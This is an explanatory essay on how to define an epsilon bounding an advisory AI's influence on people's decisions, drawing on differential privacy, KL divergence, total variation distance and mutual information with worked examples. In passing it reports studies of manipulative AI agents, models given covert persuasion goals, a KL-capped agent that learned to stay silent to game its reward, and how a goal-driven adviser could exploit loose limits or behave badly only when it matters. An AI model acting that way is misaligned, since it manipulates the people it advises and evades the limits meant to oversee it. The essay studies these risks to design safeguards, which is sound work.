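# Defining an Epsilon for an Advisory AI's Influence on Decisions

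## What would an epsilon for an AI adviser's influence measure?

An advisory AI only answers questions. It cannot move money or run code, so it changes the world only when somebody reads an answer and acts on it. An epsilon for such a system would be a single number that measures, or limits, how much its answers change what people decide. The name comes from differential privacy, where epsilon (ε) limits how much any one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. Nobody has settled what the equivalent number for advice should be. The candidates come from privacy theory, information theory, causal inference and a few recent papers on AI safety, and researchers designed most of them for other purposes.

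Confining a powerful AI to answering questions is an old safety proposal, known as "boxing". The reasoning is that the AI would have no means of acting against anyone, and people could always ignore its advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) discusses an equally old worry, that a persuasive AI can act through the people who read its answers. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. The driver was always free to overrule the assistant. Because people can have that freedom and still be influenced to almost any degree, one would want to measure the influence itself.

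### Differential privacy

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, illustrates the idea. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a version in which a researcher asks people whether they have done something illegal. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

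Someone who did the illegal thing now says "yes" with probability 3/4 and "no" with probability 1/4. For someone who didn't, these probabilities are reversed. Each pair is a probability distribution, a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to one. A "yes" is three times as likely from a guilty respondent as from an innocent one, so it is some evidence of guilt, but the respondent can plausibly attribute it to the coin. The researcher can still estimate the share p of the population that is guilty, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2.

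Privacy researchers express that factor of three as a logarithmic ratio, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other, which here is ln 3, or about 1.10. This is convenient because logarithms add when ratios multiply, so a tripling followed by a doubling is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79, the logarithm of six. The unit is the nat, which corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. One nat equals about 1.44 bits, where a bit corresponds to a doubling.

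The general definition covers any randomised procedure M that takes a dataset and returns an output. Take two datasets x and y that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

Since x and y can swap places, the log ratio of the two probabilities must lie between −ε and ε. At ε = 0, nobody's record affects the output probabilities. Two-coin randomised response has ε = ln 3. A looser definition adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side, which lets some improbable outputs exceed the limit.

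Epsilon limits how far an outcome can move from what it would have been without one person's data, however bad that would have been. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists by Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), calls the same analysis run without that person's data the opt-out scenario. In its example, Gertrude holds a $100,000 life insurance policy and is deciding whether to join a medical study. If she stays out, the study may still find that coffee drinkers have more strokes, and her insurer, knowing that she drinks coffee, may raise its estimate of her chance of dying within the year from 1% to 2%. Her premium then rises from $1,000 to $2,000. No privacy technology can prevent this, because the study didn't use her data. If she joins, her own test results might put the risk at 50%. But if the researchers release only a summary with ε = 0.01, her participation can raise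 the insurer's estimate from 2% to at most 2.02%, and her premium by at most another $20.

Differential privacy has no agreed safe value of ε that a measure of influence could borrow. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, report that there is still no standard way to choose one. Nissim and colleagues suggest a value between 1/1000 and 1 as a rule of thumb, which excludes randomised response. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that the choice is hard because privacy risk depends heavily on context, and that any rigorous measure of that risk would face the same difficulty. A rigorous measure of influence probably would too.

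### From published data to decisions

In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) prove that differential privacy is a cap on a causal effect size that medical statisticians call the risk ratio, which is the probability of an outcome when an experimenter sets the cause to one value, divided by its probability when the experimenter sets the cause to another. This ratio need not involve data or secrets, and they define the same cap for any cause and any effect. They suggest that this is why differential privacy keeps appearing in fields such as fairness. Although they weren't writing about advice, their definition applies to it directly, with the AI's answer as the cause and the person's action as the effect.

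| In differential privacy | For an advisory AI |
|---|---|
| The dataset without one person's record | The situation without the AI's answer |
| The dataset with that record | The same situation with the answer |
| The randomised procedure | The person who decides |
| The published output | The person's action |
| The opt-out scenario | The no-advice baseline |

The comparison with what a person would have done anyway is older than either field. Oberman points to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1957 defined power over someone as the ability to get them to do something they would not otherwise do.

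The experimenter needs to *set* the cause because two things can be correlated without one affecting the other. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a mother and son who share a hereditary disease. The son's survey entry reveals something about his mother, but changing his entry would not change hers. Similarly, an AI may tend to recommend an option to people who already lean towards it, and its recommendations would then match their choices even if nobody read the recommendations. An influence epsilon should count only the part of this agreement that the AI's answers cause.

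The analogy is weakest where it treats a person as a randomised procedure. In a private data release, an engineer chooses the noise, so they can prove the cap from the design before anybody uses the system. Gertrude doesn't need to know her opt-out risk, because the same factor of 1.01 applies whether it is 2% or 3%. Nobody designs the randomness in how a person responds to advice, so anyone who wants an epsilon for influence has to measure how people choose with and without the AI's answer, and the result holds only for the people and questions studied.

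A low epsilon also reduces the usefulness of advice more than that of data. A statistic about ten thousand people can be accurate even if each record barely affects it, because it combines all of their records. A single answer has no such group to draw on. Under Gertrude's ε of 0.01, an adviser could raise the chance of some choice from 20% to only about 20.2%, and it is hard to see why anyone would consult it. A good doctor has a large influence on patients and ought to. So epsilon can describe how much answers influence people, but not whether that influence is good.

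### Notation and a running example

The situation, s, is everything that bears on the decision apart from the AI's answer, including the person's question. The answer is m, and the action is a. The decision distribution gives the probability that the person takes each available action in situation s. The no-advice baseline, P0, is the decision distribution the person would have had without the answer, and Pm is the decision distribution after answer m. These distributions depend on s, but s is omitted from the notation when the situation is fixed.

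In the running example, a person chooses between options A and B, and the AI answers either "A" or "B". It gives one of the two answers at random, with equal probability, so the answer doesn't depend on what the person was already inclined to do.

| | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| No answer (P0) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After the answer "A" (PA) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After the answer "B" (PB) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
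| Average over the two answers | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Compared with silence, the answer "B" triples the probability of B, a log ratio of 1.10 nats, which is coincidentally the same as in two-coin randomised response. The answer "A" halves the probability of B. The probability of B is therefore six times as high after the answer "B" as after the answer "A", so the size of the influence depends on the comparison one picks.

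Oberman's paper uses ε for a different quantity, the share of behaviour that follows the advice. With probability ε the person does what the message directs, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. The running example fits this model exactly, with ε = 0.5. The person obeys half the time and falls back on P0 the other half, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60 after "B" and 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 after "A". This ε runs from 0 to 1, while a log ratio has no upper limit. Oberman acknowledges that the model leaves out people who use an answer to form their own plan, such as a driver who hears "turn left", infers that there is a traffic jam ahead and takes a third road. Decision distributions include that driver because they cover whatever people do, whether or not they follow the advice.

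A probability of 0.20 is ambiguous when it describes a group. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), a paper on decision theory, separates two sources of randomness in choice data, differences between people and variation in the same person's choices across occasions. If everyone in the group has a settled view, and one in five picks B unadvised but three in five pick it after the answer "B", then at least two in five have gone from certainly A to certainly B. Their probability of picking B rose from zero to one, which no finite log ratio can describe, though the figure for the group is still ln 3. If every member wavers instead, the answer may simply have tripled each one's chance of picking B. Observing each person choose once cannot distinguish these cases. The running example is about a single person who wavers, but most real data will be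 about groups.

### Tests for a candidate

Judging such measures by a list of requirements has some precedent. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) proposed five postulates for measuring the strength of a causal link, but acknowledged that not every reasonable measure has to satisfy them. The questions below deserve the same caution, because they suit an adviser whose influence might do harm. Someone with another purpose might drop one or two.

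- Does it register rare but grave actions? Suppose an answer raises the chance of a disastrous step from one in a million to one in a thousand. The probability has moved by about 0.001, which looks like nothing, but the ratio is a thousand, or 6.9 nats. Privacy has its own version of the problem: Dwork and Roth warn that too generous a δ would permit publishing a few people's complete records. Even a measure that picks up the rare action will not weigh how bad it is if it works from probabilities alone. Oberman concedes as much about total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which can be equal for a trivial change and a catastrophic one.

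- Is it zero when advice changes nothing, and only then? Oberman makes the first half a condition on any measure of an adviser's power. The second half is harder to meet. Adapting a case from Janzing and colleagues, imagine that half the population does what the AI recommends and the other half does the opposite out of spite. Whatever the answer, half of them choose B. If half would have chosen B anyway, a measure that uses only the group's totals comes out at zero, although the answer settles every single decision.

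- What baseline does it need? Some candidates compare decisions after an answer with P0, and others compare the answers only with one another. P0 is in principle observable when an AI is first deployed. Later it is less clear what it refers to, because, as Oberman notes, people who lean on advice lose some of their unaided competence.

- Can anyone estimate it? Janzing and colleagues contrast mutual information, which is how much knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the action on average, with channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the answers could produce. They regard mutual information as the influence that actually occurs and capacity as the potential influence, and they prefer mutual information, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. For an AI whose worst answers may also be its rarest, that preference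 is open to dispute.

- Does it add up over many answers? If Gertrude's data goes into two studies with ε of 0.01 and 0.02, the combined cap is 0.03. Cyffers treats this property as close to indispensable in a privacy measure, together with the rule that further processing of an output cannot weaken the guarantee. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) starts from similar axioms, data processing and additivity, to argue for channel capacity as a measure of causal strength. Adding up is no guarantee of a useful total, though. At 0.01 nats an answer and ten answers a day, the cap after a year is 36.5 nats, which rules out practically nothing.

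## How far does advice shift the probabilities of a person's decisions?

The simplest way to measure the influence of a single answer is to compare the decision distribution after it, Pm, with the no-advice baseline, P0. Of the many statistical measures of how much two distributions differ, max-divergence, KL divergence and total variation distance are the obvious candidates, because researchers in privacy or AI safety already set limits on them. Each is zero if and only if the answer leaves every probability unchanged. Otherwise, their values can differ by a factor of several thousand, mostly because of rare actions.

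### Three ways to compare two decision distributions

Max-divergence is the largest log ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

D∞(Pm ‖ P0) = the maximum, over all sets S of actions, of ln( Pm(S) / P0(S) ).

If the list of actions is finite, it is enough to check each action, because the ratio for a set of actions never exceeds the largest ratio among its members. After the answer "B", the probability of B triples, a log ratio of 1.10, and the probability of A halves, a log ratio of −0.69. The max-divergence is therefore 1.10 nats.

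This is the one-sided version, which measures only increases. Swapping the distributions gives D∞(P0 ‖ Pm), which measures the largest proportional fall, here 0.69 nats. The two-sided max-divergence is the larger of these numbers, and as Dwork and Roth note, ε-differential privacy limits the two-sided version. The choice matters when an answer dissuades someone from an option. Suppose B is calling an ambulance, and an answer lowers its probability from 0.20 to zero. The probability of A rises only from 0.80 to 1, so the one-sided max-divergence is ln 1.25 = 0.22 nats, while the two-sided one is infinite. A one-sided limit would therefore be a poor safeguard in this case.

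KL divergence is the average log ratio, weighted by the first of the two distributions:

KL(Pm ‖ P0) = the sum, over all actions a, of Pm(a) · ln( Pm(a) / P0(a) ).

For the answer "B", the KL divergence is 0.60 × 1.10 − 0.40 × 0.69 = 0.38 nats. Roth's lecture notes on privacy, *Composition Theorems* (2011), introduce it as the average-case counterpart of max-divergence.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. KL(P0 ‖ PB), which weights the log ratios by what the unadvised person would do, is 0.33 nats, close to the 0.38 nats in the other direction. But if an answer removes B altogether, KL(Pm ‖ P0) is 0.22 nats and KL(P0 ‖ Pm) is infinite. If an answer instead leads the person to take an action 1% of the time that they would never have taken without advice, KL(Pm ‖ P0) is infinite and KL(P0 ‖ Pm) is about 0.01 nats. The advised distribution should therefore go first if the concern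 is that an AI will lead people into new and dangerous actions.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Here that event is the answer "B", so the distance is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, and it stays the same if the two distributions are swapped. In Oberman's model, ε equals the largest total variation distance that an adviser can produce in one step.

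| | After the answer "B" | After the answer "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence, one-sided | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| Max-divergence, two-sided | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| KL(Pm ‖ P0) | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| KL(P0 ‖ Pm) | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.10 |

### What a limit on each would guarantee

If the one-sided max-divergence is at most ε, no action becomes more than e^ε times as likely as it was without the answer. Because this bound holds for every action, it also holds for expected harm. Dwork and Roth show that ε-differential privacy keeps a person's expected utility within a factor of e^ε, whatever the person values, provided that utilities are never negative. By the same argument, an answer with a max-divergence of ln 3 can at most triple the expected loss from a decision, and this limit can be set without knowing how bad each action would be.

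A limit on total variation distance restricts how many percentage points any action's probability can change. With a limit of 0.40, advice can raise or lower that probability by at most 40 points, whether it started at 50% or near zero.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets KL divergence as the amount of evidence an observer should expect to get. Here, the observer can see what the person chooses, but not whether they read the AI's answer. Each choice made after the answer "B" provides an average of 0.38 nats of evidence that the person had advice. An observer who began at even odds would need about twelve such independent choices to reach odds of 100 to 1.

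*Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) describes both max-divergence and total variation distance in terms of what an observer can infer from a person's choice. The two-sided max-divergence is the most that one choice can move the observer's log odds that the person was advised. Total variation distance determines how well the observer can guess from one choice whether the person was advised. In the running example, the best rule is to guess "advised" whenever the person picks B. This rule misclassifies 40% of advised people and 20% of unadvised people. These error rates add up to 0.60, which is one minus the total variation distance.

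### A rare and grave action

The answer that raises the chance of a disastrous step from one in a million to one in a thousand has a max-divergence of 6.9 nats, the log ratio found earlier, and a total variation distance of about 0.001, the change in probability. For KL divergence, multiplying the log ratio by the new probability, 0.001, gives 0.007, and the slight fall in the probability of everything else reduces this to 0.006. This answer is therefore far less influential than the answer "B" in the running example by KL divergence and total variation distance, but six times as influential by max-divergence.

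We can also treat the three values for the answer "B" as limits and calculate how high an adviser could raise the probability of the disastrous step under each, starting from one in a million.

| Limit | Highest probability of the disastrous step |
|---|---|
| Max-divergence of 1.10 nats | 3 in a million |
| KL divergence of 0.38 nats | about 4 in 100 |
| Total variation distance of 0.40 | 40 in 100 |

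Cohen and colleagues recommend KL divergence for safety because, they argue, limiting it keeps very unlikely outcomes very unlikely. It does this better than total variation distance, but 4 in 100 is not very unlikely, and a lower baseline helps surprisingly little. If the step's initial probability were one in a trillion, the same KL limit would still let it rise to about 1.7 in 100. A KL limit low enough to keep a disaster rare also restricts ordinary advice.

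Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result about heavy-tailed outcomes, where the chance of an extreme result falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With such outcomes, the average can change by an arbitrarily large amount even when the KL divergence is arbitrarily small. They study language model training, but the theorem is about distributions in general, so it can apply to advice. Suppose the chance that a company's decision loses more than t dollars is 1/t². An adviser who raises the chance of losing over a million dollars from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand adds at least about $100 to the expected loss, with a KL divergence below 0.002. The adviser could add the same $100 by raising the chance of losing over a billion dollars to one in ten million, with a KL divergence below 0.000003. By raising the chance of even larger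 losses, the adviser could add any amount to the expected loss while keeping the KL divergence under any limit above zero. If outcomes are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence does limit the change in the average.

Limits on total variation distance have a further weakness when the adviser has its own goal. Cohen and colleagues consider an AI that maximises some objective while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted rule for choosing actions. They prove that the AI makes only the actions its objective ranks highest more likely. Each added percentage point of probability uses up the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it, so the AI has no reason to add any to a second-best action. If the objective is subtly wrong, all the added probability may go to a terrible action. By the same logic, an adviser with a limit of 0.40 could add 40 percentage points to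 the probability of an action the person would never have considered.

### Actions the person would never have taken

Max-divergence is too strict for actions with a baseline probability of zero. A patient who has never heard of a drug won't ask for it. If an AI mentions the drug and the patient then asks for it one time in a hundred, the ratio is 0.01 divided by zero, so max-divergence and KL(Pm ‖ P0) are both infinite. Much useful advice works like this, because people often ask for advice to find out what their options are.

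How often advice raises an action's probability from zero depends partly on how finely one describes the actions. The probability of "asks about this particular drug" may go from zero to 0.01 while that of "asks about some treatment" stays at 0.50. Merging actions can never raise a divergence, so an adviser can look less influential when the list of actions is coarse. Dwork and Roth similarly warn that a privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a single entry in the database. A published epsilon for influence would mean little without the list of actions used to calculate it.

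The standard repair is the tolerance δ from the looser definition of differential privacy. For every set of actions S, one requires only

Pm(S) ≤ e^ε · P0(S) + δ.

With δ = 0.01, the patient's question about the drug becomes acceptable. In the running example, a δ of 0.10 lowers the ε needed for the answer "B" from ln 3 = 1.10 to ln(0.50/0.20) = 0.92. With δ = 0.40, the ε needed is zero, because 0.40 is the total variation distance. Cuff and Yu point out that the definition limits only log ratios when δ = 0 and only total variation distance when ε = 0, so the two-parameter version covers everything in between. One can exchange a small ε for a larger δ, but not the reverse. A two-sided max-divergence of at most ln 3 guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.50, but no finite ε will reduce a δ of 0.50.

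By a result in Dwork and Roth's book, an answer meets the looser limit exactly when moving at most δ of the advised distribution's probability could produce a distribution that meets the strict limit. The looser limit doesn't restrict where that δ of probability goes, so with δ = 0.001, the probability of the disastrous step can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand even if ε is zero. If a million users each received such an answer, about a thousand would take the step, compared with about one without advice.

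So δ has to be well below the probability of the worst outcome one wants to prevent. But no single δ works for both cases, because one in a million would forbid the AI from mentioning the drug and 0.01 would permit the disaster. One could set a generous δ for actions that somebody has judged harmless and a δ of zero for the rest, but this requires judging the actions themselves, which can't be done from their probabilities.

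### What one measure implies about the others

Max-divergence is the strictest of the three, in the sense that a limit on it implies limits on the others. Cuff and Yu prove that if the two-sided max-divergence is at most ε, then the KL divergence in either direction is at most ε and also at most ε². The tightest possible bound, after simplifying their formula, is

KL ≤ ε · (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1),

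which is close to ε²/2 when ε is small. For ε = 0.1 it gives 0.005, a twentieth of ε. The reason is that an answer that makes some actions slightly more likely must make others slightly less likely, and in the average the positive and negative log ratios almost cancel. For ε = ln 3 the bound is 0.55 nats, against an actual 0.38 for the answer "B". The ε² bound needs the two-sided version. The answer that removes B altogether has a one-sided max-divergence of 0.22, and its KL divergence is also 0.22, much more than 0.22² = 0.05.

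Pinsker's inequality leads from KL divergence to total variation distance:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL / 2).

For the answer "B", the bound is 0.44 and the true value is 0.40. For the disastrous step, the bound is 0.05, about fifty times the true value, so the inequality is much less informative about rare actions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) already uses KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality in work on AI decision support, but it compares the actions that a model recommends under various framings of a scenario with those it recommends under a neutral framing. This comparison does not cover what people then do with the recommendations.

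These bounds do not hold in reverse. Cuff and Yu state that a limit on the weaker measure, however small, does not even ensure that the stronger one is finite. If an action's probability rises from zero to one in a million, the total variation distance is 0.000001 and the KL divergence is infinite. If it rises from one in a trillion to one in a million, the KL divergence is about 0.000013 nats and the max-divergence is 13.8 nats. An auditor who measures a small average shift in people's decisions therefore learns almost nothing about the worst case.

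Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) show in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that if the log ratio almost always lies close to its average, a limit on KL divergence works nearly as well as a limit on max-divergence, which applies to every event, with a small δ to cover the exceptions. The log ratio of a long piece of text plausibly stays close to its average because it is the sum of many small contributions. A single decision between two options has no such contributions to average out. After the answer "B", the log ratio is either 1.10 or −0.69, and neither is close to the average of 0.38.

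Experiments on persuasion sometimes report odds ratios instead. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports them for an AI's effect on beliefs and behaviour. The odds of B are 0.25 without advice and 1.5 after the answer "B", an odds ratio of six. Its logarithm, 1.79, is the sum of 1.10 for the rise in B and 0.69 for the fall in A. With two possible outcomes, the log odds ratio is always such a sum, so its absolute value is an upper bound on the two-sided max-divergence. Published odds ratios can therefore give a rough figure for max-divergence.

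### The worst answer and the average answer

Each number so far describes one answer. An adviser gives many answers, and there are several ways to combine the numbers for those answers into one number for the adviser.

One can measure influence by the answer that shifts the decision most. In the running example this is "B", with a KL divergence of 0.38 and a total variation distance of 0.40. One can also average each measure over the answers, weighted by how often the AI gives them, which yields 0.21 and 0.25. Or one can first average the decision distributions and then compare the result with P0. The average person who consults this AI picks B with probability 0.35, so the total variation distance falls to 0.15, because the pushes towards A and B partly cancel. This last method is useful for questions about society, such as whether more people are buying B since the AI arrived, but it is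 a bad measure of how much the AI influences any particular person.

The choice between measuring the worst answer and the average matters most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 999 answers in a thousand change nothing, and the remaining one raises the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to 1. That answer has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, but the average over all answers is 0.014. An AI that behaves well almost all the time, and badly only when it matters, would score very well on the average. Differential privacy uses the worst case. The equivalent for advice is the largest max-divergence over all answers, people and situations, which is the safest definition and the hardest to establish from data.

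### Does a small epsilon block good advice?

Gertrude's ε of 0.01 would make advice nearly useless, and even much looser limits can rule out good advice. Suppose B is the correct choice and the person has only a 0.20 chance of finding it alone. An answer that raises the chance to 0.90 has a one-sided max-divergence of at least ln 4.5 = 1.50 nats. Its two-sided max-divergence is ln 8 = 2.08, because the chance of the wrong choice falls from 0.80 to 0.10. With ε = 1, the top of the range that Nissim and colleagues suggest for privacy, no permitted answer could raise the chance of the correct choice above 0.54. If the person's own chance had been 0.01, the maximum would be 0.027. Max-divergence is large for the disastrous step because the step starts from a tiny probability, and it is large for an expert's unexpected but correct suggestion for the same reason.

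Vyas and colleagues observe that leaking a few bits about a person can be a serious breach of privacy, while a few bits of copied text rarely infringe copyright. Limits on influence likewise need not use the values of ε that suit privacy. A limit of 3 nats would permit the answer that raises the probability of the correct choice from 0.20 to 0.90, and would still keep the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster below 21 in a million. But it cannot prevent harm from actions that were already fairly likely, since it would also permit an answer that raises the probability of a bad investment from 0.20 to 0.90.

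A one-sided limit also helps with warnings. If an answer reduces someone's chance of taking a dangerous dose from 30% to 0.3%, the two-sided max-divergence is ln 100 = 4.6 nats, but the one-sided divergence is only 0.35. The drawback, described earlier, is that talking someone out of calling an ambulance can also produce a small one-sided divergence.

Another reply is to limit influence only where the decision turns on the person's values. An AI's influence would then be unlimited on which dose is lethal, but limited on whether to accept a risky operation. But facts also affect decisions that depend on values. A patient who learns the survival rate may well change their mind about the operation, and should. Nor would the limit stop manipulation, because language models seem to persuade with facts, or with claims that look like facts. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth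 constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that models persuade by supplying large amounts of relevant evidence. In the paper's own experiments, models did much the same with claims that were often false. If somebody can write a list of grave actions, a more workable version would apply a strict limit to those and leave everything else free.

The most developed reply is to compare the AI's answer with a trusted reference answer, say from a good doctor or a well-understood older model, rather than with silence. If the reference would raise the probability of the correct choice to 0.85 and the AI raises it to 0.90, the one-sided max-divergence is 0.06 nats and the two-sided one is 0.41. Good advice then adds little to the measured influence, as long as the reference is good. There is a precedent in copyright research, where Vyas and colleagues call a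 generative model *k*-near access-free if its output stays within *k* bits of a "safe" model that never saw the copyrighted work. With max-divergence as the measure, the chance of an infringing output is at most 2^k times the safe model's. This kind of comparison may also make limits provable, since engineers can compare two models' answers without observing any users.

However, the number now measures how much more the AI influences people than the reference does, which changes what counts as "no advice". If the reference is itself manipulative, the AI may be too. Vyas and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which the user pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print the text, so the definition permits any other model to do the same. They consider this reasonable for copyright, but it's less comforting for advice, because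 a user who asks for reasons to stop taking their medication might get them from both models. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) goes further and proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness, with max-divergence as the measure, and still enable verbatim copying.

The reference is often an imitation of the people one actually trusts, and a limit on KL divergence from the imitation may not limit divergence from those people. Cohen and colleagues show that the AI and the trusted people can both be close to the imitation while the KL divergence from the AI to the people is infinite. For example, if the people would never take some action and the imitation gives it a tiny probability, an AI that copies the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitation and an infinite one from the people. One-sided log ratios add up along a chain, so if max-divergence is limited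 from the AI to the imitation and from the imitation to the people, it is at most the sum of those limits from the AI to the people.

Cohen and colleagues also found signs of the problem in practice. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive, and capped its total KL divergence from the underlying language model. With a cap of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Agents with a cap of 10 nats moved substantially towards the same behaviour. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays this silent. The agent was probably much further from human teachers than from the model that imitated them.

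### Correction and manipulation

Even with an ideal baseline, we can't tell from a shift in decisions whether the AI corrected a mistake or exploited a weakness. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with either a neutral or a manipulative AI agent. In emotional scenarios, such as conflicts with other people, the outcomes were as follows.

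| | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% |
| Neither | 59.0% | 46.0% |

Relative to the neutral agent, the manipulative agent has a two-sided max-divergence of 1.20 nats, a KL divergence of 0.29 and a total variation distance of 0.30. These figures are for groups of people and three broad outcomes, so they may understate the effect on individuals. If a company replaced the manipulative agent with the neutral one, the max-divergence and total variation distance would be the same, because both are symmetric, and the KL divergence would be 0.24. By these measures, removing the manipulative agent influences people about as much as introducing it.

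Costello and colleagues had participants choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first study, arguing for the theory raised average belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The sizes of the two shifts did not differ significantly in statistical terms. Among people whom the model argued out of a theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those whom it argued into one. A measure that concentrates on the largest shifts would therefore have rated arguing against the theories as the greater danger, even though about nine in ten of them were false.

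When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them stayed near 11. A limit on the size of the shift, rather than on the content of the answers, could not have separated the two effects, because the shifts had been about equal.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish by process between rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine, and manipulation, which circumvents their ability to reason. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, they gave a model a covert goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of its responses with that instruction and 8.8% without it, yet the two conditions did not differ significantly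 in how far they changed people's views or behaviour. The instruction did make a difference on some outcomes in finance and health, but one could not have inferred the use of manipulative tactics from the size of the effect.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates quantity from quality. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separately measures the loss from relying on it too much or too little. Calculating that loss requires knowing which decisions would have been right, and none of the three divergences uses that information.

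## What does the mutual information between answers and actions show?

Once everyone consults the AI, there may be no unadvised decisions left to supply the baseline P0. Mutual information doesn't require P0, because it compares the decisions people make after one answer with those they make after the AI's other answers.

### The AI's own average as the baseline

Let Pavg be the overall advised distribution, which is the average of the decision distributions after each answer, weighted by how often the AI gives that answer. In the running example, it gives B a probability of 0.35. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from Pavg:

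I(m; a) = the sum, over all answers m, of p(m) · KL(Pm ‖ Pavg),

where p(m) is the probability that the AI gives answer m. For the running example this is 0.5 × 0.129 + 0.5 × 0.168 = 0.148 nats, or 0.21 bits.

Measuring uncertainty directly gives the same number. The entropy of a distribution is the average of −ln(probability), and it is highest when all the options are equally likely. An observer who doesn't know which answer the AI gave faces an entropy of 0.647 nats about the person's choice. If the observer learns the answer, the entropy is 0.673 after "B" and 0.325 after "A". The average is 0.499, which is 0.148 lower than without the answer. Uncertainty falls only on average, because learning that the answer was "B" brings the odds closer to even and makes the choice slightly harder to predict.

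So mutual information does have a baseline, which is the AI's own average effect. Changing the baseline can change which answer looks more influential.

| | KL from P0 | KL from Pavg |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer "B" | 0.382 | 0.129 |
| After the answer "A" | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Average | 0.209 | 0.148 |

"B" has about ten times the influence of "A" when measured against silence, but slightly less than "A" when measured against the average over the AI's answers. The AI says "B" half the time, which raises the average probability of picking B to 0.35. A person who hears "A" picks B with probability 0.10, which is far from that average but close to the probability if the AI had said nothing.

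The average decision distribution across possible answers is easy to mistake for the distribution without advice. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewarded AI agents for influencing one another. An agent simulates the other actions it could have taken, predicts how a second agent would respond to each, and averages those responses. Its reward is the KL divergence of the second agent's actual decision distribution from this average, and the expected reward is the mutual information between their actions in a given state. The paper describes the average as what the second agent would do if it did not consider the first. That description would be wrong in the running example, where the average probability of picking B is 0.35 but a person who hears nothing picks B with probability 0.20.

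### Steering and uniform push

A short calculation connects the two baselines. For any answer m and action a,

ln( Pm(a) / P0(a) ) = ln( Pm(a) / Pavg(a) ) + ln( Pavg(a) / P0(a) ).

Now average both sides over the answers and the actions that follow them. The left side becomes the average KL divergence from P0, and the first term on the right becomes the mutual information. The last term doesn't depend on which answer the AI gave, so its average is just the KL divergence of Pavg from P0. Therefore

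average KL(Pm ‖ P0) = I(m; a) + KL(Pavg ‖ P0).

In the running example, the AI's total influence is 0.209. The mutual information accounts for 0.148 of this, or about 70%. This part is steering, the influence that depends on which answer the AI gives. The remaining 0.061 is a uniform push, which would show up in the person's overall behaviour even if nobody recorded the answers.

Push and steering can differ greatly in size. Suppose a person is evenly split between A and B, the AI recommends each half the time, and the person follows its recommendation with probability 0.9. The person still chooses B half the time on average, so sales of B would not change and the push is zero, but the steering is 0.37 nats.

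### An adviser that always gives the same answer

If the AI in the running example always says "B", the person picks B with probability 0.60 instead of 0.20. The KL divergence from P0 is 0.38 nats, and all of this influence is uniform push because the mutual information is zero. There is only one answer, so Pavg equals PB, and an observer learns nothing new from seeing the answer.

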